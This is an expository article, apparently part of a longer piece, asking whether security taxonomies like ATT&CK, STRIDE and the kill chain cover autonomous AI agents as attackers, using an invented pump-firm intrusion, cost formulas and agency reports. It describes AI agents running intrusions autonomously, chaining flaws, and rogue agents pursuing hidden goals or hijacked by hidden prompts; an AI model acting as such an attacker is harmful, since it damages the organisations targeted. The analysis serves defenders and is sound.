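# Are security taxonomies built for human attackers still complete when the attacker is an autonomous AI agent?

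## What security taxonomies classify and what it means for one to be complete

A security taxonomy is a shared classification of attacks on computer systems. It lets a bank and a hospital describe similar break-ins in the same words, compare their defences and warn each other. The best known is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles mainly from observed intrusions. Three older schemes, the kill chain, the Diamond Model and STRIDE, are still standard references.

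The people who designed security taxonomies had human attackers in mind. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide which to use next, can now carry out much of an intrusion, and security specialists disagree about what this means for the taxonomies. Some think the existing categories already cover AI attackers as one more variant, others think the categories need additions, and others think an agent acting without human direction is an entirely new kind of attacker. Judging between these views requires some idea of what the taxonomies classify and what it could mean for one to be complete.

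### The four layers of a threat model

A threat model is a defender's account of who may attack and how, and it has four layers. The actor layer describes the attacker's motive, skill and resources. The action layer lists what the attacker does, such as forging an email or copying a password. The sequence layer puts those actions in order and records which depend on which. The fourth layer estimates likelihood and timing, such as how many attacks a firm should expect in a year and how long an intruder will have before somebody notices. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites data from the security company Mandiant in which intruders in 2025 spent a median of fourteen days inside a network before detection.

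The layers can change separately. If a criminal gang hires twice as many people, the actor and the estimate change while the list of actions stays the same. A new way of copying passwords changes the action layer and perhaps nothing else. Whether AI has put a taxonomy out of date therefore depends on which layer has changed and whether the taxonomy ever described that layer.

### One intrusion in four frameworks

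In an invented example, an intruder sets out to steal the drawings for an industrial pump maker's next model. The table lists each step of the theft and the label it would receive in three of the four schemes. A dash means that no category fits.

| What happens | Kill chain stage | STRIDE category | ATT&CK tactic and technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder finds the names of an accounts clerk and a supplier on the firm's website | Reconnaissance | – | Reconnaissance: Search Victim-Owned Websites |
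| The intruder hides a remote-access program in a PDF invoice | Weaponization | – | Resource Development: Develop Capabilities |
| The intruder emails the invoice to the clerk under the supplier's name | Delivery | Spoofing | Initial Access: Phishing |
| The clerk opens it, and a flaw in the PDF reader lets the hidden program run | Exploitation | Elevation of privilege | Execution: Exploitation for Client Execution |
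| The program schedules itself to restart every morning | Installation | Tampering | Persistence: Scheduled Task/Job |
| The program connects to a server that the intruder rents | Command and control | – | Command and Control: Application Layer Protocol |
| The intruder copies an administrator's password from the computer's memory | Actions on objectives | Information disclosure | Credential Access: OS Credential Dumping |
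| The intruder logs in to the file server as the administrator | Actions on objectives | Spoofing | Lateral Movement: Remote Services |
| The intruder sends the drawings out of the network | Actions on objectives | Information disclosure | Exfiltration: Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The kill chain describes an intrusion as a sequence of seven stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) defined the stages at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They took the term from military targeting doctrine, in which a failure at any step between finding a target and striking it prevents the strike. An intruder also has to get through each stage to reach the next, so a mail filter that blocks the false invoice protects the drawings as well as a lock on the file server would. The paper pairs the stages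 with six kinds of countermeasure: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the clerk's computer can detect the attack, a patch for the PDF reader denies it, and data execution prevention, a memory protection, can disrupt it.

Hutchins and colleagues were writing about human attackers who run intrusions by hand. They contrast these "manually operated" intrusions with the viruses and worms of earlier years, and they describe the intruder at the command-and-control stage as having "hands on the keyboard". They also reason that intruders have to reuse tools and servers to keep an operation economical, which helps defenders recognise those tools and servers the next time.

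The Diamond Model has no column because it is a way of describing any one row in full. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, treat every step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. When the invoice arrives, the capability is the doctored PDF, the infrastructure is the intruder's mail account, and the victim is the clerk. The adversary is a blank, as it usually is when analysts first discover an event. Formally an event is a list of pairs, each joining a feature to the analyst's confidence in it:

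E = ⟨⟨Adversary, Confidence⟩, ⟨Capability, Confidence⟩, ⟨Infrastructure, Confidence⟩, ⟨Victim, Confidence⟩, …⟩

The dots stand for further features: start and end time, phase, result, direction, methodology and resources. Analysts link events into threads by phase, then group threads that share features. If a valve manufacturer receives an invoice from the same mail account, the two cases probably belong together.

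This scheme describes the actor in more detail than the other three. Caltagirone and colleagues separate the adversary operator, who conducts the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who stands to benefit. For example, a rival pump maker could be the customer and hire a freelancer as the operator. The distinction affects the defence because a rich customer can hire another operator if the first one fails, while a freelancer working alone may give up at a simple obstacle.

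STRIDE belongs to the action layer, but it sorts actions by their effect on a product. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it in *The threats to our products*, a memo for Microsoft's product teams to use at the design stage. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The table has dashes because some actions don't affect the product. Reading a public website, for example, does nothing to a PDF reader. The categories also don't depend on who the attacker is. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, and one of their examples is a user who deletes sensitive files by accident. Microsoft's current documentation, *Threat modeling framework*, links each of the six categories to a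 security control.

ATT&CK covers the action layer in much finer detail. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". In the row about the administrator's password, the tactic is Credential Access and the technique is OS Credential Dumping. Below techniques are sub-techniques, such as reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Below those are procedures, the exact ways particular groups did it. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks and cloud services, has since grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, released in October (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

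The ATT&CK matrix does not fix the order in which an intruder uses the techniques. ATT&CK also has entries for actors, with 178 groups in the Enterprise part, but these mostly record named groups and the techniques investigators have seen them use, so they do not help with a new attacker. Zhang objects that the kill chain and ATT&CK are both "built retrospectively" from observed behaviour, and proposes describing possible attackers in advance by six attributes: technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

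None of the four schemes estimates the likelihood or timing of an attack. The Diamond Model has a field for when an event happened, and ATT&CK's link to real incidents gives a rough idea of which techniques are common. Strom and colleagues mention separate methods for scoring vulnerabilities and calculating risk. In practice, defenders estimate likelihood and timing separately and use those estimates alongside the taxonomy.

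### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

Two newer lists have AI in their titles. One is ATLAS, MITRE's companion to ATT&CK, which covers attacks where AI is the target. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations "targeting AI-enabled systems". Under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, MITRE's data file for ATLAS lists poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples of what an attacker leaves behind.

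The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, covers the risks an organisation takes on when it deploys its own agents. Its first entry is goal hijack, illustrated with hidden prompts that made AI office assistants leak data. The tenth entry, Rogue Agents, comes closest to covering AI as the attacker. Auth0, a company that sells login software, explains it as compromised agents that act outside their intended scope or pursue hidden goals. These are still agents that the organisation let in. If somebody else's agent breaks into the pump firm, and the firm runs no AI, little in either list applies.

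AI attacks take two forms, depending on who chooses the steps. In an AI-assisted attack, a human decides each step and uses AI for parts of the work. The intruder at the pump firm might have a language model write a convincing invoice and fix a faulty script, but still choose which clerk and server to target, and when. In an autonomous attack, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, whether or not a human set the goal. For example, someone might tell an agentic offensive framework (software that lets a language model run attack tools and decide what to do next) to get the drawings. If the clerk ignores the invoice, the agent tries a different employee without asking anyone.

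Published labels do not always make clear which form a case took. In its October notes, MITRE calls a breach of Mexican government infrastructure "AI-assisted", but that label alone does not show how many of the decisions a person made.

Every cell in the table can stay the same for the autonomous version of the attack. Only the Diamond Model's definitions fit awkwardly. It defines the operator as the "person(s) conducting the intrusion activity", but here software does that work, and the person who wanted the drawings looks more like the customer. Whether it is good that the table stays the same depends on what the defender wanted to use it for.

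### Coverage, discrimination and guidance

People who call a taxonomy complete may mean any of three things. The most familiar is coverage: every observed action has a category. ATT&CK had a gap of this kind until 2019. Its tactics led up to the theft of information, and an attacker who wiped a firm's disks, or encrypted them for ransom, was pursuing an aim that no tactic named. MITRE added one, called Impact. Gaps like that are easy to see and fairly easy to repair, at least once somebody has reported the attack. Many victims never do, and Strom and colleagues do not present ATT&CK as exhaustive. (They also speak of a defender's "ATT&CK coverage", which is something else, namely how many of the listed techniques that defender can detect or block.)

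Discrimination means that the categories separate attackers or attacks that differ in danger. ATT&CK covers the pump firm's intrusion but does not meet this second test. A student showing off and a foreign intelligence service could each produce the same ATT&CK column, though only the intelligence service is likely to return with better tools. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack on the basis of techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. Sometimes the techniques do not even separate intruders from staff. An intruder who runs ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, is performing the technique ATT&CK calls System Network Configuration Discovery, and so, in a sense, is a technician who runs it to fix a connection.

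The third sense is guidance, meaning that classifying an attack correctly leads the defender to the right response. The kill chain is fairly strong on this, since an analyst who has placed an event at the delivery stage can look up countermeasures for that stage. It is weak on discrimination, because theft, sabotage and the use of one machine as a stepping stone to others all fall under a single stage, actions on objectives. ATT&CK also lists detections and mitigations, but its guidance is uneven. For example, an analyst can correctly identify Valid Accounts, the technique of logging in with genuine credentials, and still not know what to do, because Strom and colleagues say that the use of an account would rarely justify an alert without further context.

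A correct label can also point to a response that is too slow. Suppose the pump firm's plan for a stolen administrator password is to call the IT manager, who will change it within a day. That may be fast enough against a person who spends two weeks exploring the network. If an agent uses the password to reach the drawings in ten minutes, the change comes too late, even though the classification was right at every step.

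Much of the disagreement over AI attackers comes from switching between these senses of "complete". If one person shows that everything an agent did has an ATT&CK number, and another objects that the numbers don't indicate how dangerous the agent is, both can be right, because the first is talking about coverage and the second about discrimination.

### When a taxonomy is finished

Researchers in information systems have tried to say in general terms when a classification is done. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, looked at 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business, and in 30 of them could find no stated method at all. Their own definition is strict. A taxonomy T is a set of n dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

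T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. By this standard, ATT&CK is hardly a taxonomy, because one technique can serve several tactics and one action can fall under several techniques. In an example from Strom and colleagues, a group that uses PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and dump credentials has used three distinct behaviours at once.

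The method begins with purpose. The builder asks who will use the taxonomy and for what, and derives from the answer a "meta-characteristic", the broad property from which every other characteristic has to follow. The builder then works in rounds, either examining real cases or reasoning from concepts, until a set of ending conditions holds. Eight of these are objective:

- The builder has examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
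- The last round merged or split no objects.
- The last round added no dimensions or characteristics.
- The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics.
- Every characteristic has at least one object under it.
- No dimension repeats another.
- No characteristic repeats another within its dimension.
- No combination of characteristics repeats another.

Five more are matters of judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, with few enough dimensions to keep in mind (the suggested number is seven plus or minus two). It should be robust, which here means that it differentiates the objects well enough to be of interest. It should also be comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Comprehensiveness is close to coverage, and robustness is close to discrimination. None of the five really corresponds to guidance, because a category can explain an attack very well without showing the defender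 how to respond.

Two of the objective conditions bear directly on AI attackers. One is that the last round of revision changes nothing, and ATT&CK does not meet it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 14 tactics and 216 techniques for the October 2025 release. In April 2026 MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, and the October 2026 release added more techniques, some of them concerned with AI. Because attackers adapt, a catalogue of their behavior will probably never stop changing, so steady additions are weak evidence that AI in particular has made it incomplete.

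Taken literally, the rule against empty categories forbids a category for a kind of attacker that nobody has yet observed. MITRE similarly bases ATT&CK on real incidents, but makes exceptions for published attack research that intruders seem likely to adopt. Anyone who wants a category for undirected agents therefore has to produce an observed case or argue for an exception.

These conditions should not carry too much weight. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers apply the method inconsistently and need more guidance on evaluating the results. Nickerson and colleagues themselves aim for useful taxonomies and say that "best" or "correct" ones cannot be defined. The only sufficient test of usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

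Nickerson and colleagues start from a taxonomy's purpose, and that starting point still holds for security taxonomies, which are complete only relative to a purpose. In their example, buyers who care about a computer's processing power need a different taxonomy from buyers who care about what they can do with it, and neither taxonomy is defective. STRIDE has no category for three of the nine steps at the pump firm. That doesn't matter to the designer of a PDF reader, but an analyst reconstructing the theft would miss a third of the steps. ATT&CK has a label for all nine, which may be all that a team writing up the incident afterwards needs. But a team that has just seen the administrator's password leave the clerk's computer can't use those labels to work out how many minutes remain, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

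## The case that autonomous attackers break the assumptions behind these taxonomies

The argument that the taxonomies are out of date is about what defenders do with the labels, so it does not depend on finding an unlabelled step in the theft at the pump firm. In *A Manifesto for Post-AI Security*, Luigi Di Biasi (2026) argues that since the 1970s much of the security field has rested on the hidden premise that the attacker is human.

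### The hidden premise

Human attackers choose and order their actions under limits of time, skill, attention and money. Defenders can therefore protect themselves by making an attack more expensive, slower or less likely to succeed, without making it impossible. The attacker will then probably give up, take longer or choose another target.

The premise that cost and resources limit attackers is easy to find in older work. Hutchins and colleagues, who devised the kill chain, reasoned that defenders who adapt faster than intruders raise the cost of a successful intrusion. Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, ranked threats by how harmful they are and noted that people generally consider those with more funding, talent, time or organisational support more dangerous. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

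The assumption that attackers are limited is harder to find in the categories themselves. Di Biasi names STRIDE among the schemes built around limited attackers, yet STRIDE's categories apply equally to a user who deletes files by accident. That assumption enters later, when a product team decides which of the listed threats are worth the expense of fixing.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, write the attacker's side of the calculation as a formula:

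U = p × q × V − C

V is what the target is worth to the attacker, and p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching it. The factor q, between 0 and 1, is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the loot to be, and C is the cost of the operation. The attack stays attractive as long as U is above zero.

Suppose the pump drawings are worth $50,000 to a rival, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.8. The expected gain is $4,000, so a human intruder whose labour costs $3,000 will go ahead. If the firm adds a login check that takes another $1,500 of work to get round, the intruder would expect to lose $500 and will look for another victim. But suppose an agent can do the original job for $60 and get round the check for another $30. The expected profit is still $3,910, so the check does not deter the agent's owner. If the check instead stopped most attempts and cut p to 0.001, the expected gain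 would be $40, and even the agent's owner would expect to lose money.

So the argument works against defences that rely on effort to put attackers off, and much less against defences that block them. Di Biasi concedes that agents remain bounded by computing power, tools, safeguards and access, and that much classical reasoning still applies to them. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues even want to exploit those limits, with decoy systems that make an agent waste time and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The claim that survives these concessions is that an attack's cost no longer rises in step with the human work it would once have needed. (*Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds human motives to the list of assumptions, which matters mainly for agents that nobody directs.)

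Di Biasi describes four changes when the attacker is an agent: scale, speed, reasoning continuity and what the manifesto calls skill democratization, or skill diffusion.

### Scale

Scale affects the estimate of how likely an attack is. The limits of human labour have kept most people safe from attackers who study their victims.

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the recipients of a spam campaign hardly changes its cost, but guessing passwords from personal details costs twice as much for twice as many victims, because somebody has to research each one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. It may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

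Attackers who do research their victims therefore need rich ones, which are hard to find. In Herley's example, if one target in 100 is profitable, a set of clues might identify a profitable one with 90% confidence. If only one in 100,000 is profitable, a target picked using the same clues has a 0.09% chance of being profitable.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observed that attackers could put a lot of effort into one valuable target or a little into each of millions, but almost never both, and predicted that language models would let them do both. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, apply the argument to agents. They consider a technically capable criminal who is short of labour and wants the largest total profit from many different victims. Agents let this criminal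 reach more victims because they can look for flaws in obscure software that no human would have found worth attacking. Once inside, they can also tailor the attack to each victim by reading the victim's files and deciding what would make the most money.

The table shows the effect with invented figures for an attack on 1,000 small manufacturers.

| Attack | Total cost | Firms that pay | Gain per paying firm | Profit |
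|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends every firm the same false invoice | $2,000 | 2 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| A person studies each firm and tailors the attack | $800,000 | 20 | $10,000 | −$600,000 |
| An agent studies each firm and tailors the attack | $5,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $95,000 |

The agent in the last row succeeds half as often as the person in the row above but still makes money, because its failures cost almost nothing. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think that agents' mistakes and invented findings will not hinder attackers much.

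A cost of $5 per firm is plausible for the break-in itself. *Mako* (2026) describes an autonomous system for attacking websites that went through a set of 104 practice targets for $478.99, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. But that figure leaves out finding real victims and turning access into money, and Herley thinks the second is usually the hard part. A thief with a stolen bank password, for example, needs a "mule" to receive the money and send it on by a method the bank can't reverse, and each mule can make only one or two transfers.

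Carlini and colleagues tested part of this work on half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with far fewer false alarms, but cost roughly $60 to $100. The more thorough search therefore still had a noticeable cost in 2025, but they argued that the cost would keep falling.

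Computer worms also attack thousands of firms at almost no cost to the attacker. But according to Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, copies of a worm all try the same thing, so a defence that holds against one will typically hold against all. An agent that writes a different invoice for every clerk may get past a defence that stopped its earlier attempts.

Small firms can no longer assume that their size keeps attackers from studying them. If the pump firm's risk register correctly describes tailored phishing but rates it as unlikely, only the rating is wrong.

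### Speed

An attacker's speed affects the sequence layer and the estimate of timing. Defenders who divide an intrusion into stages tend to treat each stage as another chance to intervene, which assumes that a human attacker needs time to move between stages.

A mail filter that rejects a false invoice ends the intrusion whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The problem is with countermeasures that detect something and then send a person to deal with it. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, object that such routines assume threats "evolve more slowly than the human decision cycle".

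Lohn has a formula for defences of this kind, which aim to hold an intruder up until somebody notices. If defenders detect intruders at a rate λ, and an intruder needs time τ to get past each of n defences, the chance of getting past all of them undetected is

L = e^(−λτn)

Suppose the pump firm has five defences and takes ten hours, on average, to notice an intruder working on one. A person who needs ten hours for each defence gets through unnoticed less than 1% of the time (e⁻⁵). An agent that needs one hour for each gets through unnoticed about 61% of the time (e^−0.5). If the firm also learns to detect intruders ten times faster, the agent's chance falls below 1% too. The outcome depends on the attacker's speed relative to the defender's, so a fast attacker is dangerous mainly to defenders who haven't sped up as well.

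An agent cannot speed up every step of an attack. Lohn points out that a phishing attack depends on when the recipient responds to the email, and that stolen files move no faster than the network allows. Many attackers also go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. At the pump firm, the clerk might take two days to open the invoice, but the steps after that, from installing the program to logging in to the file server, could shrink to minutes. The kill chain spreads those steps over three stages, and an analyst who counts on a separate chance to step in at each stage may have only one chance in total.

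### Reasoning continuity

Reasoning continuity means that one agent, or a set of agents with shared records, tracks the whole state of an attack throughout. It affects the sequence layer and removes the human limits on attention and memory.

Suppose three people rob the pump firm. The first gets the clerk's password on Monday and passes it to a colleague, who starts work on Thursday. Nobody has told the colleague that the clerk's account can't open the file server, so the colleague tries it there, fails six times and sets off an alert. Handovers like this slow an attack down, and the mistakes they cause help defenders notice it. An agent that recorded the clerk's permissions on Monday would not try the file server. Li and Zhu, writing about defensive agents, explain that a persistent memory of earlier results lets an agent connect what it sees now with something it learned weeks before. Attackers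 can build agents with the same kind of memory.

Di Biasi particularly stresses what the manifesto calls the next-step problem. A person who has found one flaw may consider the job done, while an agent with a goal goes on to look for what the flaw makes possible. The agent can then combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in, by a route nobody planned in advance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said autonomous attacks remained limited partly because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Later evidence suggests that persistence can make up for some of these weaknesses. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* discusses a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the attacker took about 17,000 actions. Most of them led nowhere, but SC Media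 argues that no human could keep that up for days. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted detection gave the first warning, so a persistent attacker is not necessarily hard to detect.

Defenders can therefore no longer assume that a long operation will contain pauses and confusion. Di Biasi expects agents to leave different traces, which defenders will have to learn to recognise.

### Skill diffusion

Skill diffusion, the spread of expert attack ability to people without that expertise, affects the actor layer. Advanced skill has been scarce, and the people who had it usually worked for organisations with money and patience, so an analyst who saw sophisticated behaviour could reasonably suspect a well-resourced actor.

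That inference depends on how many such intrusions each group carries out, and it can fail when those numbers change. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions with a custom-built exploit, intelligence services carried out 80 and criminals 20. If agents enable criminals to carry out 300 more, criminals account for 320 out of 400, and a defender who still infers a spy from a custom-built exploit will be wrong four times out of five. The pump firm might search for a quiet long-term foothold while a gang got ready to encrypt its disks.

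The inference already had exceptions before AI agents. Schneider noted that designing an attack can take far more or fewer resources than launching it, and criminals have long used tools written by more skilled people. But a ready-made tool does the same thing everywhere, and its user is stuck when it fails. An agent can adapt the attack for a user who doesn't understand it. Carlini and colleagues expected little benefit for states, which already have the resources they need, so the gap between strong and weak attackers should narrow mainly because weak attackers improve. Di Biasi writes that the shortage of skill has eased but still exists.

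### The changes by layer

The next table shows which parts of a threat model each change affects. A dash means that the change has no direct effect there.

| Change | Actor | Action | Sequence | Likelihood and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A small group can run a campaign that used to need a large one | – | – | Ordinary firms can expect tailored attacks |
| Speed | – | – | Several stages may pass before a person can intervene | Defenders have less time to respond |
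| Reasoning continuity | One agent can replace several specialists | – | Each result can shape every later step, without handovers | Attacks contain fewer delays and revealing mistakes |
| Skill diffusion | Sophisticated behaviour is weaker evidence of a well-resourced actor | – | – | More people can attempt advanced attacks |

The action column is empty because none of the four changes requires an agent to do anything to a computer that a person could not have done. ATT&CK and STRIDE mostly describe this layer. Researchers who survey what agents can do seem to find the old headings adequate for that purpose. For instance, *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the uses of agents in attack and defence along the established cybersecurity lifecycle.

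The changes also compound. If the spread of skills produces five times as many capable groups, and each can attack ten times as many targets, the average firm can expect fifty times as many attempts.

Continuity reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a network has five defences and an attempt gets past any one of them one time in twenty. An attacker who starts afresh every time will need about 3.2 million attempts, on average, to get past all five at once. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that they can always get past a defence they have beaten once, and these need only about a hundred attempts. A patient person can learn this way too, but might take weeks to make a hundred attempts, while an agent might make them in an afternoon.

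Each attempt also gives defenders a chance to catch the attacker. In one of Lohn's examples, a network has 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to break, and the defenders detect 5% of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, all of whom learn, the chance that any of them gets in is below 5%. The calculation assumes that the defenders repair every broken defence whenever they catch an attacker. A four-person security team may not manage that if it gets fifty times as many alerts. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues call the ability to turn alerts into action "absorption" and expect it to remain scarce even when AI makes detection plentiful.

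### Missing categories and wrong estimates

The taxonomies could still be complete even if all of this is true. The argument shows that defenders who assume attackers have human limits will make bad decisions, but a bad decision can come from either a missing category or a wrong estimate about an existing one. We can tell which by correcting the estimates, keeping the categories the same, and checking whether the defender would now decide well. If so, the estimate was wrong. If the taxonomy still puts two attacks that need different responses in the same category, it is missing a category.

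The car industry has a scheme that makes the difference easy to see. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a method that rates how feasible an attack is by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A low total means an easy attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives the standard's example values, which include the following:

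- Time: 1 point for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months
- Expertise: 0 points for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert
- Feasibility by total: high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, very low from 25

An attack that needs an expert and six months, and scores nothing on the other factors, has 23 points and a low rating. If an agent lets a proficient person do it in a week, it has 4 points and a high rating. The carmaker should now treat the attack much more seriously, even though its name, the factors and the rating bands have not changed.

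Ratings can change this much without AI. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) presents an attack on a car's lane-keeping that works without confidential design data. Removing that requirement took 13 points off the total and raised the feasibility rating by two bands. People who certify secure chips appear to treat agents similarly. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under time, a factor evaluators already use.

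By this test scale is a wrong estimate. Lohn's formula for defences that block attackers outright already contains the number of attempts, N:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Here L is the chance of at least one breach, p the chance that a single defence fails and n the number of defences. With six defences that each fail one time in ten, a thousand independent attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. A million attempts against nine such defences have the same chance. A thousandfold increase in attacks therefore requires three more defences but no new concept, at least if the defences fail independently.

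The problem with speed is also mostly a wrong estimate, though correcting it can have drastic consequences. Once the pump firm knows it has only ten minutes to respond to a stolen administrator password, it can see that it needs a system that locks the account automatically.

Skill diffusion is a less clear case. An analyst can correct the odds, as in the example of the spies and the criminals, and keep the same list of actors. But if sophistication no longer separates dangerous attackers from the rest, the analyst needs another characteristic that does. That characteristic may already be among Zhang's six attributes, which include money, time and organisation. These used to come together with skill, but an agent can supply skill without them.

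The best candidate for a missing category is reasoning continuity, the degree to which an attacker uses earlier discoveries to choose its next steps. Two intrusions at the pump firm could produce identical ATT&CK columns even if one attacker used every discovery this way and the other moved haphazardly between machines. ATT&CK doesn't score the links between techniques, so analysts have no existing score to correct. The Diamond Model joins events into threads, so an analyst could use it to record the links, but it has no standard way to mark one intrusion as more tightly connected than the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for new categories.

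Di Biasi wants more than an additional category, and compares the situation to 1994, when Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. Cryptographers then developed new methods based on different mathematics. The comparison sets a demanding standard, because Shor identified exactly which assumptions would fail and under what conditions. Di Biasi acknowledges that nobody has yet done this for AI attackers. Most of the failures the manifesto describes are closer to a key that has become too short than to a cipher that no longer works.

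## The case that existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers as variants

Government agencies that respond to AI-run intrusions have mostly decided that the existing categories still work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took this position in its alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). By then it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used these frameworks against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA concluded that the frameworks increase attackers' speed and scale, so they reach more organisations and try a wider variety of attack paths, but do not change their tactics, techniques and procedures or the vulnerabilities they target.

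Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said much the same six days earlier, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC added that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it said the tools have real advantages over unaided human attackers, because they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale.

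These are first-hand findings from people who have handled many cases, but there are two reasons to be cautious about generalising from them. The frameworks began as software for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to test it, so they unsurprisingly run mostly attacks that testers already knew. The NCSC also described the frameworks as noisy and warned that future ones might not be. Agencies learn about intrusions that somebody notices, so they would be less likely to hear about a quiet agent using an unfamiliar method.

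Many people in the security industry agree with the agencies. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid Security, says AI has changed the economics, speed and scale of break-ins but not fundamentally how they happen (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). His company sells one of the established defences, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Scepticism about novelty is older than the current wave of attacks. At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference for ATT&CK users, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary gave a talk on "forever techniques" and called the "ever-evolving threat landscape" a cliché that does not reflect reality.

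### Techniques describe behaviour, whoever performs it

The definition of an ATT&CK technique such as OS Credential Dumping does not depend on whether a person or an AI agent runs the command. Software that monitors for programs reading LSASS's memory will raise the same alert in either case. A defender who can already detect and block the technique therefore has some protection against agents, even without knowing that the attacker is one.

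ATT&CK can even describe an attack that runs without a human operator. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. It exploited flaws in two network services, guessed passwords, and used logins that some machines accepted from others without a password. An analyst could now label those steps Exploitation of Remote Services, Brute Force and Remote Services.

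Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, applies the same reasoning to whole intrusions. Koch uses "attack compression" to mean a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination an attacker needs to complete one or more steps. During reconnaissance, an agent can summarise a firm's job advertisements and supplier relationships. It can then write a convincing email to the firm's helpdesk and, once inside, read internal files to work out which account to go after next. People have done all of this for years, but Koch argues that agents can raise the risk by making each phase cheaper and faster, without inventing a new class of attack.

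Koch's paper synthesizes existing sources and relies partly on an earlier NCSC assessment, so its agreement with the agencies is not independent evidence, but it makes the position more precise. If compression is the only change, a list of phases and techniques will stay accurate while each one takes less effort.

The same label applies whether the attacker is an agent or a person. People who hold the absorption view can accept this when the defender would respond the same way to both, which is true for the false invoice but probably not for the stolen administrator password.

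### Computers permit the same operations to every attacker

Another argument is that the operating system under attack checks what an account may do, and that a command's result is the same whether a human or an AI agent chose it.

Koch's main case study shows how this works. Copy Fail is a flaw in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. It lets anyone with a low-privilege account on a machine become root, the account with complete control. An attacker must first get access to the machine, for example with a stolen login. With that access, a student, a criminal gang and an AI agent would all gain the same control, and the same patch would stop all three.

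On this argument, STRIDE should hold up best among the older schemes, because Copy Fail is elevation of privilege whether a human or an AI agent exploits it. Teachers still start from STRIDE's six categories when a system contains AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes an exercise in building a STRIDE threat model of a system with an agent.

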